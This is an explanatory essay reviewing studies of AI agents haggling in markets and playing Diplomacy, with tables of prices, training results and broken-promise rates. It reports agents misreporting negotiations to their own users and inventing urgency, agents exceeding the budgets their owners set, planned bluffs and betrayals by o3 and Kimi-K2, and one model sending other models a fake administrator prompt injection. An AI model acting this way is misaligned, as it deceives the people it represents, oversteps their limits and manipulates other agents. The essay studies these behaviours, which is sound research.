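| Comparison | Difference in price per item | Approximate 95% range |
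|---|---|---|
| Opus sells instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus buys instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller asked for aggressive bargaining | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Buyer asked for aggressive bargaining | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

These differences are large for a market with a median price of $12. In one extreme case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

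But even Opus didn't bargain like a strong optimizer. In the market where the bicycle went for $65, the buyer's agent had announced in its first post that it could pay up to $100. The seller's agent asked for only $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled on the midpoint. Neither agent seems to have made much use of the other's limit or tried hard to hide its own.

### Did tough instructions make a difference?

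Sellers who wanted an aggressive agent received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Adjusting for asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which could have been chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

Instructions may still matter. The range for aggressive buyers is so wide that they might have saved as much as Opus did, or paid several dollars more. Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions, so its evidence about models is stronger than its evidence about instructions. The MIT researchers had far more negotiations and could detect modest differences that would be easy to miss among 69 people. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which prompting strategies affected how well agents performed.

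The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked an agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the act throughout its sales. But a negotiating style changes the price only if the other side responds to it or if it changes the agent's own offers.

### A disadvantage that owners did not notice

In the survey after the experiment, people rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could have been due to chance.

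The employees could compare their results across the four markets without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. A person may also care more about getting the right snowboard than about saving a few dollars. In an ordinary market, an owner wouldn't see what another agent could have got.

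The setting was unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked together, Anthropic gave them the money, and little was at stake in any one deal. One of them wanted colleagues to see him as "nice and not a haggler". Companies negotiating a large, one-time contract may give their agents very different instructions. Opus may also have been better at finding promising buyers and sellers, in which case the price differences would overstate its skill at haggling.

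### Weak buyers and weaker sellers

An earlier simulation suggests that the disadvantage can be larger when the gap between models is wider. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from PieArena's, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from well below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price.

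The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
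| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer. The 14 percent figure is the fall in the price paid, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes it as lost profit. Profit would fall by a larger percentage, because the seller's costs stay the same. If goods cost the seller 80 percent of their retail price, for example, raising the discount from 6.1 to 17.4 percent would cut the profit by about four-fifths. The average payments of over $1.2 million depend heavily on the real estate in the sample.

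As in the MIT competition, the best terms per deal didn't always bring the highest total profit. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed relatively few sales. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen models closed more, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 struck the best balance between margin and number of sales, and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini's high margins are surprising given the house sales described earlier, in which its sellers typically ended at their minimum price. A model's toughness evidently depends a good deal on the task and the prompt.

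### Spending the whole budget

Some agents conceded more than their owners had authorized. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget 11.8 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 exceeded its budget 6.3 percent of the time. The rate was below 3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's newer models. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent with $500 to spend on a $1,000 iPhone agreed to pay $900. Weak models acting as sellers sometimes sold below cost, most often when the buyer's budget was very low.

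A generous budget caused a different problem. Buyers with more money tended to accept the first price within their budget, although their instructions were to get the lowest price possible. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. These agents treated the budget as their reservation price, the most a buyer should be willing to pay. If the same product is available elsewhere at the retail price, a buyer should pay no more than that, however much money its owner has.

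The average discount was almost 9 percentage points larger with the lowest budgets than with the highest. Some of that gap would appear even if all the buyers haggled equally hard, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't stay within it without a discount. But the overpayments show that a high budget can hurt the agent's owner. An owner may do better to set a lower limit, provided the agent respects it. Schelling's buyer does something similar by sending an agent who has no authority to pay more.

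### When the owner stays in the conversation

In most of these tests, the owner gave instructions once and took no further part. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, from October 2026, tested what happens when an agent can consult its user during the negotiation. Its main comparison covered 11,200 runs with eight models and seven bargaining games. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. In the runs with a user, only one side's agent had a user to consult. Both sides' agents always ran on the same model.

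When an agent had a user, its side's payout rose by 13.7 percent on average. The gain was 36 percent in a simple sale and 26 percent in a game about dividing $100. Agents with a user made an average of 5.0 offers instead of 2.9, and they conceded in smaller steps in six of the seven games. They showed no clear gain in two games where the sides had to divide several kinds of items and could benefit from trading. Firmness is less useful in those games because an agent also has to discover what the other side values.

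The gain depended on what the user said. It disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". A proper conversation at the start, followed by neutral answers, produced about half the gain. Instructions can therefore change the terms an agent gets, at least when they come from a conversation about that negotiation. But in a deal over price alone, two users could not both gain from firmer haggling.

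Agents with a user also bluffed more. The share that presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit rose from 3 to 17 percent. One user called a figure a strong target and warned the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side the figure was "non-negotiable". These bluffs were only weakly related to better payouts.

Some agents also misled their own users. In 14.3 percent of the games with a user, the agent misreported the talks, falsely claimed to have done something or invented a reason to hurry. The rate was 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. One agent urged its user to accept a deal, saying the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Misleading the user didn't improve payouts, and the rate was still 8.6 percent when the user gave only neutral answers. A user who sees only the agent's reports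 can't tell whether the other side is refusing to concede or the agent has stopped bargaining.

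## A buyer trained only to maximize its gain

Most of the models in the earlier tests had no special training in bargaining, and general training tends to make models agreeable. Training a model to maximize its gain from each deal should bring it closer to a strong optimizer than any prompt would. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer this way and recorded how its bargaining changed during training.

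### What the buyer was rewarded for

The buyer, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, haggled over Amazon products with a seller that was a copy of the same model without the buyer's training. Each knew only its own limit, the buyer's budget or the seller's cost, and could send up to six messages. Software blocked any offer by the seller below its cost, so the buyer couldn't gain from the seller mistakenly selling at a loss.

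After each negotiation, the buyer received a reward:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

If the buyer's budget is higher than the seller's cost, the buyer's reward is its share of the surplus, which is the difference between the two. One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, so the surplus was $32.76. Before training, the model paid its full $56 budget and earned a reward of zero. After training, it paid $30 and earned (56 − 30)/32.76 = 0.79.

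Failing to agree also earned 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget or broke the required format, the talks ended with a reward of −1. When the cost was higher than the budget, any sale would have scored −1, so walking away was the buyer's best option. The reward did not depend on fairness, honesty or how long the talks lasted.

The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the buyer negotiate for the same product several times, eight in this case, and compares the rewards. It then adjusts the model to make the responses from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. Each adjustment used 64 products, so 60 adjustments took about 31,000 negotiations.

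### Four phases

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 adjustments, its opening offers fell steeply because lower prices brought higher rewards. It also soon stopped exceeding its budget.

From about the 12th adjustment to the 20th, the buyer opened so low that the talks often deadlocked, with the buyer still arguing and the seller still refusing. The deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The average reward stopped rising because the many failures offset a few very cheap purchases.

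Only the buyer was learning, so its refusals couldn't train the seller to give in sooner. Between the 20th and 30th adjustments, the buyer raised its opening offers slightly and the deal rate recovered.

In the last phase, the opening offers fell again but the deal rate stayed at about 90 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to better persuasion. The buyer may instead have learned when to raise its offer after a low opening. The published training curves include opening offers, deal rates and the length of the talks, but not the later offers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

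### Better prices than larger models got

The researchers then tested the buyer on 128 products that it hadn't seen in training, against the same kind of seller.

| Buyer | Talks that ended in a deal | Buyer's share per deal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 92% | 84% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92% | 44% | 0.40 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 91% | 37% | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 92% | 33% | 0.32 |
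| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 73% | 24% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as the trained buyer. It was also instructed to spend as little as possible, yet it closed only as many deals as the trained buyer and took less than half as large a share of each. But the trained buyer had practiced on this seller thousands of times, and the larger models hadn't practiced at all.

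A seller run by GPT-5.4 was a fairer test because the buyer had not trained against it. The trained buyer closed 75 percent of its talks with this seller and earned an average reward of 0.41. GPT-5.4, as the buyer, closed 91 percent and earned 0.18. Dividing average reward by deal rate gives the trained buyer a share of about 54 percent per deal, compared with 20 percent for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer closed fewer deals but earned more overall because it got better terms.

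### What the persuasion consisted of

In the cologne sale, the buyer opened at $10 and said it was "really tight on budget". The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer then offered $30, said "I can go no higher", and the seller accepted.

The buyer could have paid $26 more, so its last statement was a bluff. The seller had bluffed too, since it could have accepted as little as $23.24. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that the buyer had capped its offer at $30 and that this left a reasonable profit, so the false limit seems to have helped the buyer.

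Otherwise, the buyer's persuasion was basic. It didn't say why the cologne was worth less than $70 or mention a cheaper shop. Even its opening line closely follows an example in its instructions, in which a buyer says it is "tight on budget" and offers $10 for an apple. This is only one conversation, and the buyer may have argued better over other products. Liu and colleagues didn't count false statements, so we can't tell whether their training made bluffing more common. Similar training did make agents less honest in *Used Car Salesbots?*, as mentioned earlier.

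The low opening offer may have mattered more than the words. In the same paper, untrained models did worse when they knew the other side's limit and the other side didn't know theirs. With GPT-5.5, for example, a seller with this advantage took only 41 percent of the surplus, and a buyer with it took 33 percent. The paper's explanation is that the better-informed agent moved its price toward the other's extreme opening offer. A seller that does this would also lower its price in response to a $10 offer that came without any argument. Researchers could test this by letting the trained buyer send only prices.

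### Which side conceded

In the cologne sale, the buyer made two concessions, raising its offer from $10 to $25 and then to $30. The seller's stated price went from $30 up to $35 and back to $30. The buyer bargained better than its concessions alone suggest, because no sale was possible below $23.24, so the first $13.24 it conceded cost it nothing. The untrained buyer conceded only $6, from $50 to $56, but paid $26 more.

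The buyer also conceded when it had to. Liu and colleagues told some sellers to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer reached a deal with 40 percent of them, compared with less than 7 percent for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer's average reward was 0.12, which implies that it took roughly 30 percent of the surplus per deal, compared with 84 percent from ordinary sellers. So it must have agreed to much higher prices when the seller held out.

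By contrast, sellers who pleaded desperately kept only about 9 percent of the surplus per deal. So the buyer had learned to make large concessions to hard sellers and to draw them from soft ones.

A strategic seller could exploit this. If failed talks count as zero, ordinary sellers kept about 15 percent of the surplus on average and stubborn ones about 28 percent, even though most of the stubborn sellers' talks failed. A seller also learning from its gains would have had an incentive to become more stubborn.

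A model can bargain this way without being trained to maximize its surplus. In a tournament of five models run by Bergemann and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up a larger fraction of its remaining room to concede in each round than any other seller. It took 77 percent of the surplus and closed 96 percent of the possible deals, the highest on both measures.

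### Training that made models yield

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and got a very different result. They first trained the models to imitate records of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then used GRPO to train them in negotiations against GPT-4.1.

The first stage of training, imitation, made both models tougher negotiators. The smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 rose from 22 to 41 percent per deal. The larger model held out so much as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97 to 49 percent. The second stage reversed both changes. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell to 20 percent, and the larger model closed 99 percent of its deals as a seller, on terms about as good as before any training.

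Yielding made sense for the larger seller. It initially took 39 percent of the surplus per deal, or about 38 percent per negotiation with failures counted as zero. After imitation, its share per deal was at most 68 percent in any price range, but only 49 percent of negotiations succeeded, so it could have earned at most about 34 percent per negotiation.

The smaller buyer's decline is harder to explain. Bergemann and colleagues attribute it to the reward, which gave an agent no points for surplus whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. This probably explains why the smaller model, as a seller, became less careful about its own limit. When no good deal with OpenAI's o3-mini was possible, it still made a deal 6.5 percent of the time, up from 0.25 percent after imitation. Liu and colleagues' buyer lost a full point for exceeding its budget and almost never did so.

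But their buyer also earned nothing for walking away, and it became much tougher. The rest of the reward may explain the difference. Bergemann and colleagues awarded up to 1.5 points for working commands and consistent offers, but only up to 1 point for the share of the surplus. Their models also practiced against a different opponent and had fewer parameters, so we can't determine the cause by comparing the two studies.

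### Sellers that learned to trade

The experiments so far concerned price alone. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to negotiate, as sellers, contracts with seven to ten terms. The sellers practiced against two GPT models that didn't learn.

A seller's reward was the value of the contract on a scale from 0 (its worst possible contract) to 1 (its best), with small deductions for formatting errors and long talks. It lost 0.3 points if it failed to reach a deal. Even the worst contract was better than none, so these sellers had more reason to concede than the cologne buyer did.

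The researchers tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, neither of which was used in the training. They also tried two learning rates, which determine how much each adjustment changes the model. The table shows the average scores, with failures counted as −0.3.

| Seller's parameters | Untrained | Lower learning rate | Three times that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
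| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.504. At the lower rate, the larger models improved more with training, but at the higher rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved most. The link between size and improvement is uncertain because Tabacof and Joglekar trained each size only once at each rate, and the two smallest models have a different design from the others.

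The larger trained sellers opened high and then conceded. At the higher rate, the 31-billion model named specific terms in its first message in almost every negotiation, compared with 26 percent before training. Those opening terms would have been worth 0.76 to it on average, and it settled for about 0.62. The 12-billion model gave up about as much.

Some of the sellers' improvement came at the buyers' expense. For the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers trained at the lower rate, the buyers' losses equaled 88 and 93 percent of the sellers' gains. At the higher rate, they equaled 55 and 48 percent, and the two sides' combined value rose. A model rewarded only for its own gain can therefore learn to find better trades as well as to take more from the other side.

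In one car sale, the 12-billion-parameter seller asked for $42,500 and the buyer offered $40,000. The seller said it would accept that price if the buyer also bought an annual service plan and accessories. The buyer agreed only to the service plan, and the seller accepted. The seller had at least asked for something in exchange for its concession, which the untrained sellers in the earlier car negotiations often failed to do.

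One seller learned to hold out instead. Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest model at ten times the lower rate, and the share of its talks that ended in a deal fell from 94 to 88 percent. In the failed talks, it repeated nearly the same refusal in all 12 of its turns. Holding out raised its average score by 0.11 against GPT-5.6 Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, but didn't help against Claude Sonnet 5. The seller seems to have exploited a weakness of the GPT models, but only one buyer from each family was tested, so the family may not be the reason.

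A seller with several buyers can also give up on one and turn to another. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller that had to divide a limited number of messages among several buyers. Untrained models tended to concentrate on whoever made the highest early bid. The trained seller learned to sound out other buyers and more often found one with a larger budget.

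### When both sides learn

A fixed opponent can't adapt, so the learner may pick up tricks that work only on that opponent. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared training against a fixed opponent with training both sides at once. Their agents divided books, hats and balls that they valued differently, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In the joint training, each side was a separate model with its own reward and sometimes practiced against earlier versions of the other.

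The table shows how often the trained agents reached a deal. GLM-5.2 is a leading Chinese model that none of them had practiced with. The ranges cover the two models in each jointly trained pair.

| Agent | Training opponent | With that opponent | With a copy of itself | With GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | A model that was also learning | 52% | 63–64% | 59–66% |
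| Qwen3.5-9B | Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 56% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Pro, not learning | 86% | 46% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | A model that was also learning | 97% | 71–72% | 93–95% |

The contrast is starkest in the first row, where an agent that agreed with its untrained partner 87 percent of the time almost always failed to agree with a copy of itself. It had apparently come to rely on its partner to accommodate it, which its copy would not do.

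Joint training reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. The larger pair agreed with each other 97 percent of the time, but each model agreed with a copy of itself only about 71 percent of the time, so the two had partly adapted to each other. The smaller pair failed to agree in almost half of its negotiations.

The larger jointly trained agents made their extra deals without giving everything away. They earned an average of 0.56 and 0.63 against GLM-5.2, measured by how much they valued their items and counting failed negotiations as zero. The agent that had practiced against DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 0.52.

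Joint training had worse results in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where the buyer and seller haggled over price alone. Both became aggressive instead of converging on an even split, and they closed fewer deals than untrained agents did. The results may differ between the two games because agents that value books and hats differently can both gain from a better trade.

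## Diplomacy: alliances, promises and betrayal

A buyer and a seller usually settle everything in one deal, but players in the board game Diplomacy agree on moves they will make later, and nothing forces them to keep their word. To win an ally, a player often has to give something up in return for a promise.

In Diplomacy, the players control seven European powers in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, each of which lets its owner keep one army or fleet, and the first player to control 18 wins. Each turn, the players talk in private and then write secret orders, which all take effect at once. Conflicts are decided by strength, without dice. Each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for each neighboring unit that supports it, and the stronger side wins. If the sides are equal, the defender stays. Meta AI, which built the best-known Diplomacy program, points out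 that no agreement is binding, so players can misrepresent their plans and make conflicting deals.

### Giving ground to gain an ally

Suppose a single German army holds Belgium, and England and France each have one unit next to it. If either attacks alone, the attack is 1 against 1 and fails. If France supports an English attack, England wins 2 to 1 and gets the supply center. France gets no center from the attack and can only hope that England will return the favor.

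A Diplomacy player can concede by supporting a rival's move, leaving a province, pulling back from a border or, under the usual rules, accepting a draw instead of playing on for a win. Each power starts with only three or four of the 22 units on the board. A player who never yields gives the other six no reason to support it and a good reason to support one another.

But conceding can do more harm in Diplomacy than in a sale. After the bicycle seller lowers her price, she can still sell to the dealer instead. A Diplomacy player who gives up a supply center loses a unit, and the other side gains one. A player who had four units against five now has three against six, and enters the next negotiation in a weaker position.

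### How CICERO planned and talked

In 2022, Meta researchers presented CICERO, a program that played the full game of Diplomacy with people, including the conversations. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program.

The planner began by predicting everyone's moves from the board and the messages so far. It treated each player as choosing an action *a* with a probability proportional to

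τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

Here τ(*a*) is the probability that a typical human player would choose the action after the same conversation, *Q*(*a*) is the score the player could expect from it, and a larger λ gives human habit more weight. Suppose people in France's position would keep a promise to England 80 percent of the time and attack 20 percent of the time, and attacking would raise France's expected score by 0.1. The formula then gives a 40 percent chance of an attack if λ is 0.1 and a 65 percent chance if λ is 0.05. The planner could therefore allow for people who usually keep their promises but break them when the gain is large enough.

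After choosing its own orders, CICERO gave the language model a pair of *intents*: the moves CICERO planned to make and the moves it aimed to get the other player to make. The language model wrote a message to fit them. Other programs then discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have helped an opponent too much. CICERO repeated the process as new messages arrived.

CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league and averaged 25.8 percent of the available points, while its human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It finished in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

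### Winning without persuading

CICERO won at Diplomacy more often than people did but was less persuasive and less deceptive, according to a study described in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). The researchers examined 24 games between CICERO and people, with over 27,000 messages. Limiting what CICERO could say barely changed its score. The study casts doubt on whether CICERO's success shows that a program can negotiate better than most people, even though the game's publisher, Avalon Hill, promised that "the most skillful negotiator will climb to victory".

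So CICERO seems to have won mainly through its choice of moves. Cooperation could still be important, because players can also cooperate without words. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the game without messages, they signal their intentions through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes an expert player, Zijlstra, on Diplodocus, the program Meta built for this version. Germany normally relies on armies, but Diplodocus played it as a naval power early in the game. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening because staking everything on one alliance feels "uncomfortably committal".

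This resembles the commitments that Schelling described. Any player can promise to leave a neighbor alone, but a player who builds fleets has fewer armies to attack that neighbor with. The neighbor can see this on the board and doesn't have to trust the promise. The player is also more vulnerable to an attack by the neighbor, which may be why people find the opening uncomfortable.

### Did CICERO lie?

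Meta's researchers tried to keep CICERO truthful by basing its messages on the moves it planned, and they described it as largely honest. Critics disagreed, and *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%* (Cross, 2026) repeats the charge that CICERO learned to make promises it never intended to keep and broke alliances when this was most useful.

A broken promise alone doesn't prove that CICERO lied, so one would need to compare each promise with CICERO's plan when it sent the message. Suppose CICERO, playing France, plans to support England and says so. Germany then offers a better deal, the planner recalculates, and France attacks England. The message was true when CICERO sent it, so by that standard it wasn't a bluff. But England can't tell the difference and has lost just as much as if it had been one.

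CICERO's design allowed this kind of betrayal. Its planner considered how a message would affect the current turn's moves but not how it would affect trust later in the game, a limitation that Meta's researchers acknowledged. CICERO could therefore break an earlier promise if it found a better move. It was found to deceive less than people did, which suggests that tying messages to plans made some difference, but doesn't show that CICERO was reliable.

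### General-purpose models play France

CICERO learned from tens of thousands of human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play without special training by describing the board in text and listing the legal moves. In their main test, each model played France in 20 games, and Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral, played the other six powers. Each negotiation phase had three rounds of messages, and the games ended by 1925 on the game's calendar.

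A model's score was the number of years it survived after 1900 plus the number of supply centers it held at the end, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored 41.2 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored 40.6. A weak model, Gemma-3-12b, scored 29.4.

The other players rated their relationships with o3 much more favorably than those with Kimi-K2, after allowing for the size of its forces. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these good relationships held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from friendly players, so they ran the test again without messages.

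| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 79% |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 2% |

The result fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. The lead grew by about 2.5 points when the models couldn't talk. A rough calculation from the reported probabilities suggests that a change of this size would occur by chance more than a third of the time if talking made no difference. The comparison also doesn't show which model's results changed. Kimi-K2's messages may have helped it by frightening weak opponents, while o3 lost nothing.

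Talking may also make a model's reasoning worse. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on planning puzzles, board games and negotiations, including Diplomacy. It found that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, was otherwise a strong planner, but extensive social interaction could make its reasoning less coherent. A model might therefore play worse when negotiation is allowed, even if it concedes nothing.

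Better tactical instructions mattered much more than o3's good relationships. Small models often ordered their units to stay where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompts to discourage this, at one point telling the models that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". With the most aggressive prompts, Devstral-Small won nine of its ten games as France, up from three.

### From an ultimatum to an invasion

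In one of the published games, a concession went unrewarded. Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In the fall of 1906, Italy had armies in Venice and in Tyrolia, which borders Munich, and France wanted to protect Munich.

France demanded that Italy withdraw both armies, one to Trieste and the other to Rome. If Italy complied, France would move its own army from Piedmont to Tuscany, and the two countries could "discuss" a demilitarized zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, it would face "war with a French boot on your throat".

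France's offer was worse than it sounded, because it presented an advance into Tuscany, an Italian province bordering Rome, as part of a peace agreement. Beyond that, France offered only a discussion. Italy gave up the position that threatened Munich and received nothing that would make an attack on Italy harder.

France invaded Italy in the spring of 1908, even though Italy had done everything France asked. Kimi-K2 noted in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy and could attack Rome with support from a nearby fleet. A supported attack has a strength of 2, which is enough to dislodge an unsupported defender.

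A more careful Italy could have asked France to move its army out of reach before withdrawing its own. It could also have kept armies in both Rome and Venice, so that one could support the other. An attack on Rome would then have failed at 2 against 2, unless another French unit interfered. Such precautions would have made the agreement worth keeping for France even if France didn't care about honesty.

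In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. o3 demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Kimi-K2 agreed, although Turkey still had a defensible position. Russia took Constantinople and immediately moved against Ankara, another Turkish supply center. By the fall of 1905, Turkey had no centers left. o3 then asked Kimi-K2 to disband its last fleet in return for an "honourable exit". Kimi-K2 again agreed, and also passed on information about Italy.

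Duffy and colleagues think Kimi-K2 bullies weaker models and submits to stronger ones. These games can't establish this, because Kimi-K2's position changed along with the strength of its opponents. It was the dominant power as France but was under attack as Turkey. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replaying the Turkish position with a weak model as Russia.

### Counting broken promises

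To see how often such betrayals happen, Duffy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find promises in the messages and check them against the next orders. They did this for eight games with each of four models. The table shows the percentage of each kind of promise that each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack, or to defend | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support another unit |
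|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. Kimi-K2 made more promises to join attacks, which all four models often broke, but this explains little of the difference. With Gemini's mix of promises, it would still have broken about 48 percent. Kimi-K2 broke its promises of peace noticeably more often than the other models did.

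Many of the broken promises may not have been lies. A model that failed to provide promised support counted as breaking its word, even if it had forgotten or written the order incorrectly. The game software rejected roughly 6 to 14 percent of orders in the main tests, and support orders were especially difficult for models. The judge was also imperfect, as different runs of GPT-4o agreed 84 percent of the time in a check on 50 messages.

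Breaking promises more often didn't bring a clear advantage. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5 in the main test, only about a point less than Kimi-K2. Mistral-Small broke more of its promises than Gemini in every category and scored 31.1. Playing the board well probably matters more than being willing to betray. Similarly, frequent lying wasn't necessary for a good result in the PieArena business cases.

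Another experiment tested deceit more directly. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the researchers told Turkey to improve these relationships by a particular method. The other powers all ran on Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies both worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The relationships changed most when Turkey used a prompt injection like the one in the MIT competition, a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to answer "Yes, my liege". But this command changed only what the other models said about Turkey, and the experiment didn't test whether they gave up territory.

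### How o3 won Every's games

In June 2025, the online publication Every streamed games between leading models, using an earlier version of this software. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, with seven playing in each game, and reports that the best ones learned to lie and betray.

Every's newsletter (2025) describes a game that OpenAI's o3 won. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, seemed close to winning, o3 organized a coalition to stop it while secretly protecting it from elimination. At the last moment, o3 turned on the others and won. Anthropic's Claude models kept seeking peace even when this meant certain defeat.

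According to Firstpost, which relied on Duffy's account, o3 persuaded Claude to abandon its alliance with Gemini by raising the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed and eliminated Claude and won the game. Every's own newsletter confirms o3's deception and Claude's preference for peace, but doesn't mention the draw. Every's rules do support the claim that the draw was impossible, because the only way to win is to be first to 18 centers and there is no provision for a shared victory.

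If the story is accurate, Claude was willing to compromise but made its concession in return for a draw that o3 could not deliver. Checking whether the rules allowed a draw would have been enough to expose the offer.

These games show that o3 could keep up a deception for a long time, but not that it won because of deceit. In Duffy and colleagues' tests, o3 was also the better player when nobody could send messages. The highlights Every presented came from dozens of games in which models played different countries against different opponents, so luck and position may explain some of the results. The models are also far behind the best ones of late 2026.

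### What a promise is worth when only one player can win

The way a draw is scored affects how much a player should value an ally. Suppose A and B control 17 supply centers each and nobody else is left. A can attack, and either A or B will then win. If a draw counts as half a win, A should attack only if its chance of winning is above 50 percent, but if a draw counts for nothing, A should attack if it has any chance of winning. B can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to attack before the other does.

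Some promises can still be trusted at first. Suppose an early betrayal would give A a 30 percent chance of winning the game, while keeping the alliance for a few more years would give it 45 percent, even after allowing for the risk that B strikes first. A strong optimizer would then keep its promise. It would break the promise once betrayal offered the better chance of winning, so a sensible ally would keep some units at home.

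Betrayal damages the attacker's reputation within the game, because the remaining players can see who attacked whom. They can't see the private promise that the attacker broke, however, so the damage may be smaller than if the agreement had been public. In an anonymous league or a test that starts afresh each time, the damage also doesn't carry over to the next game.

CICERO's league awarded points for draws and for games that reached the time limit, as well as for wins, so two allies could both do well. Duffy and colleagues gave any model that survived until 1925 at least 25 points, more than half of o3's average. But they instructed the models to control 18 supply centers and added "Nothing else will do." A model that followed this instruction had no reason to value a compromise that left it safely in second place, even though that result would have earned it points. So the broken promises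 don't show how the same models would treat an ally if their instructions gave some value to a shared result.

More recent experiments with other games suggest that models' honesty depends heavily on the incentives. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models played games over ten rounds, announcing what they would do before acting. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost every announcement in another. The researchers could also read the models' private plans, which avoids some of the uncertainty about CICERO. In the games with the most deception, the models had planned over 90 percent of their broken announcements in advance. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was at least 96 percent in two games, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about avoiding a crowded bar.

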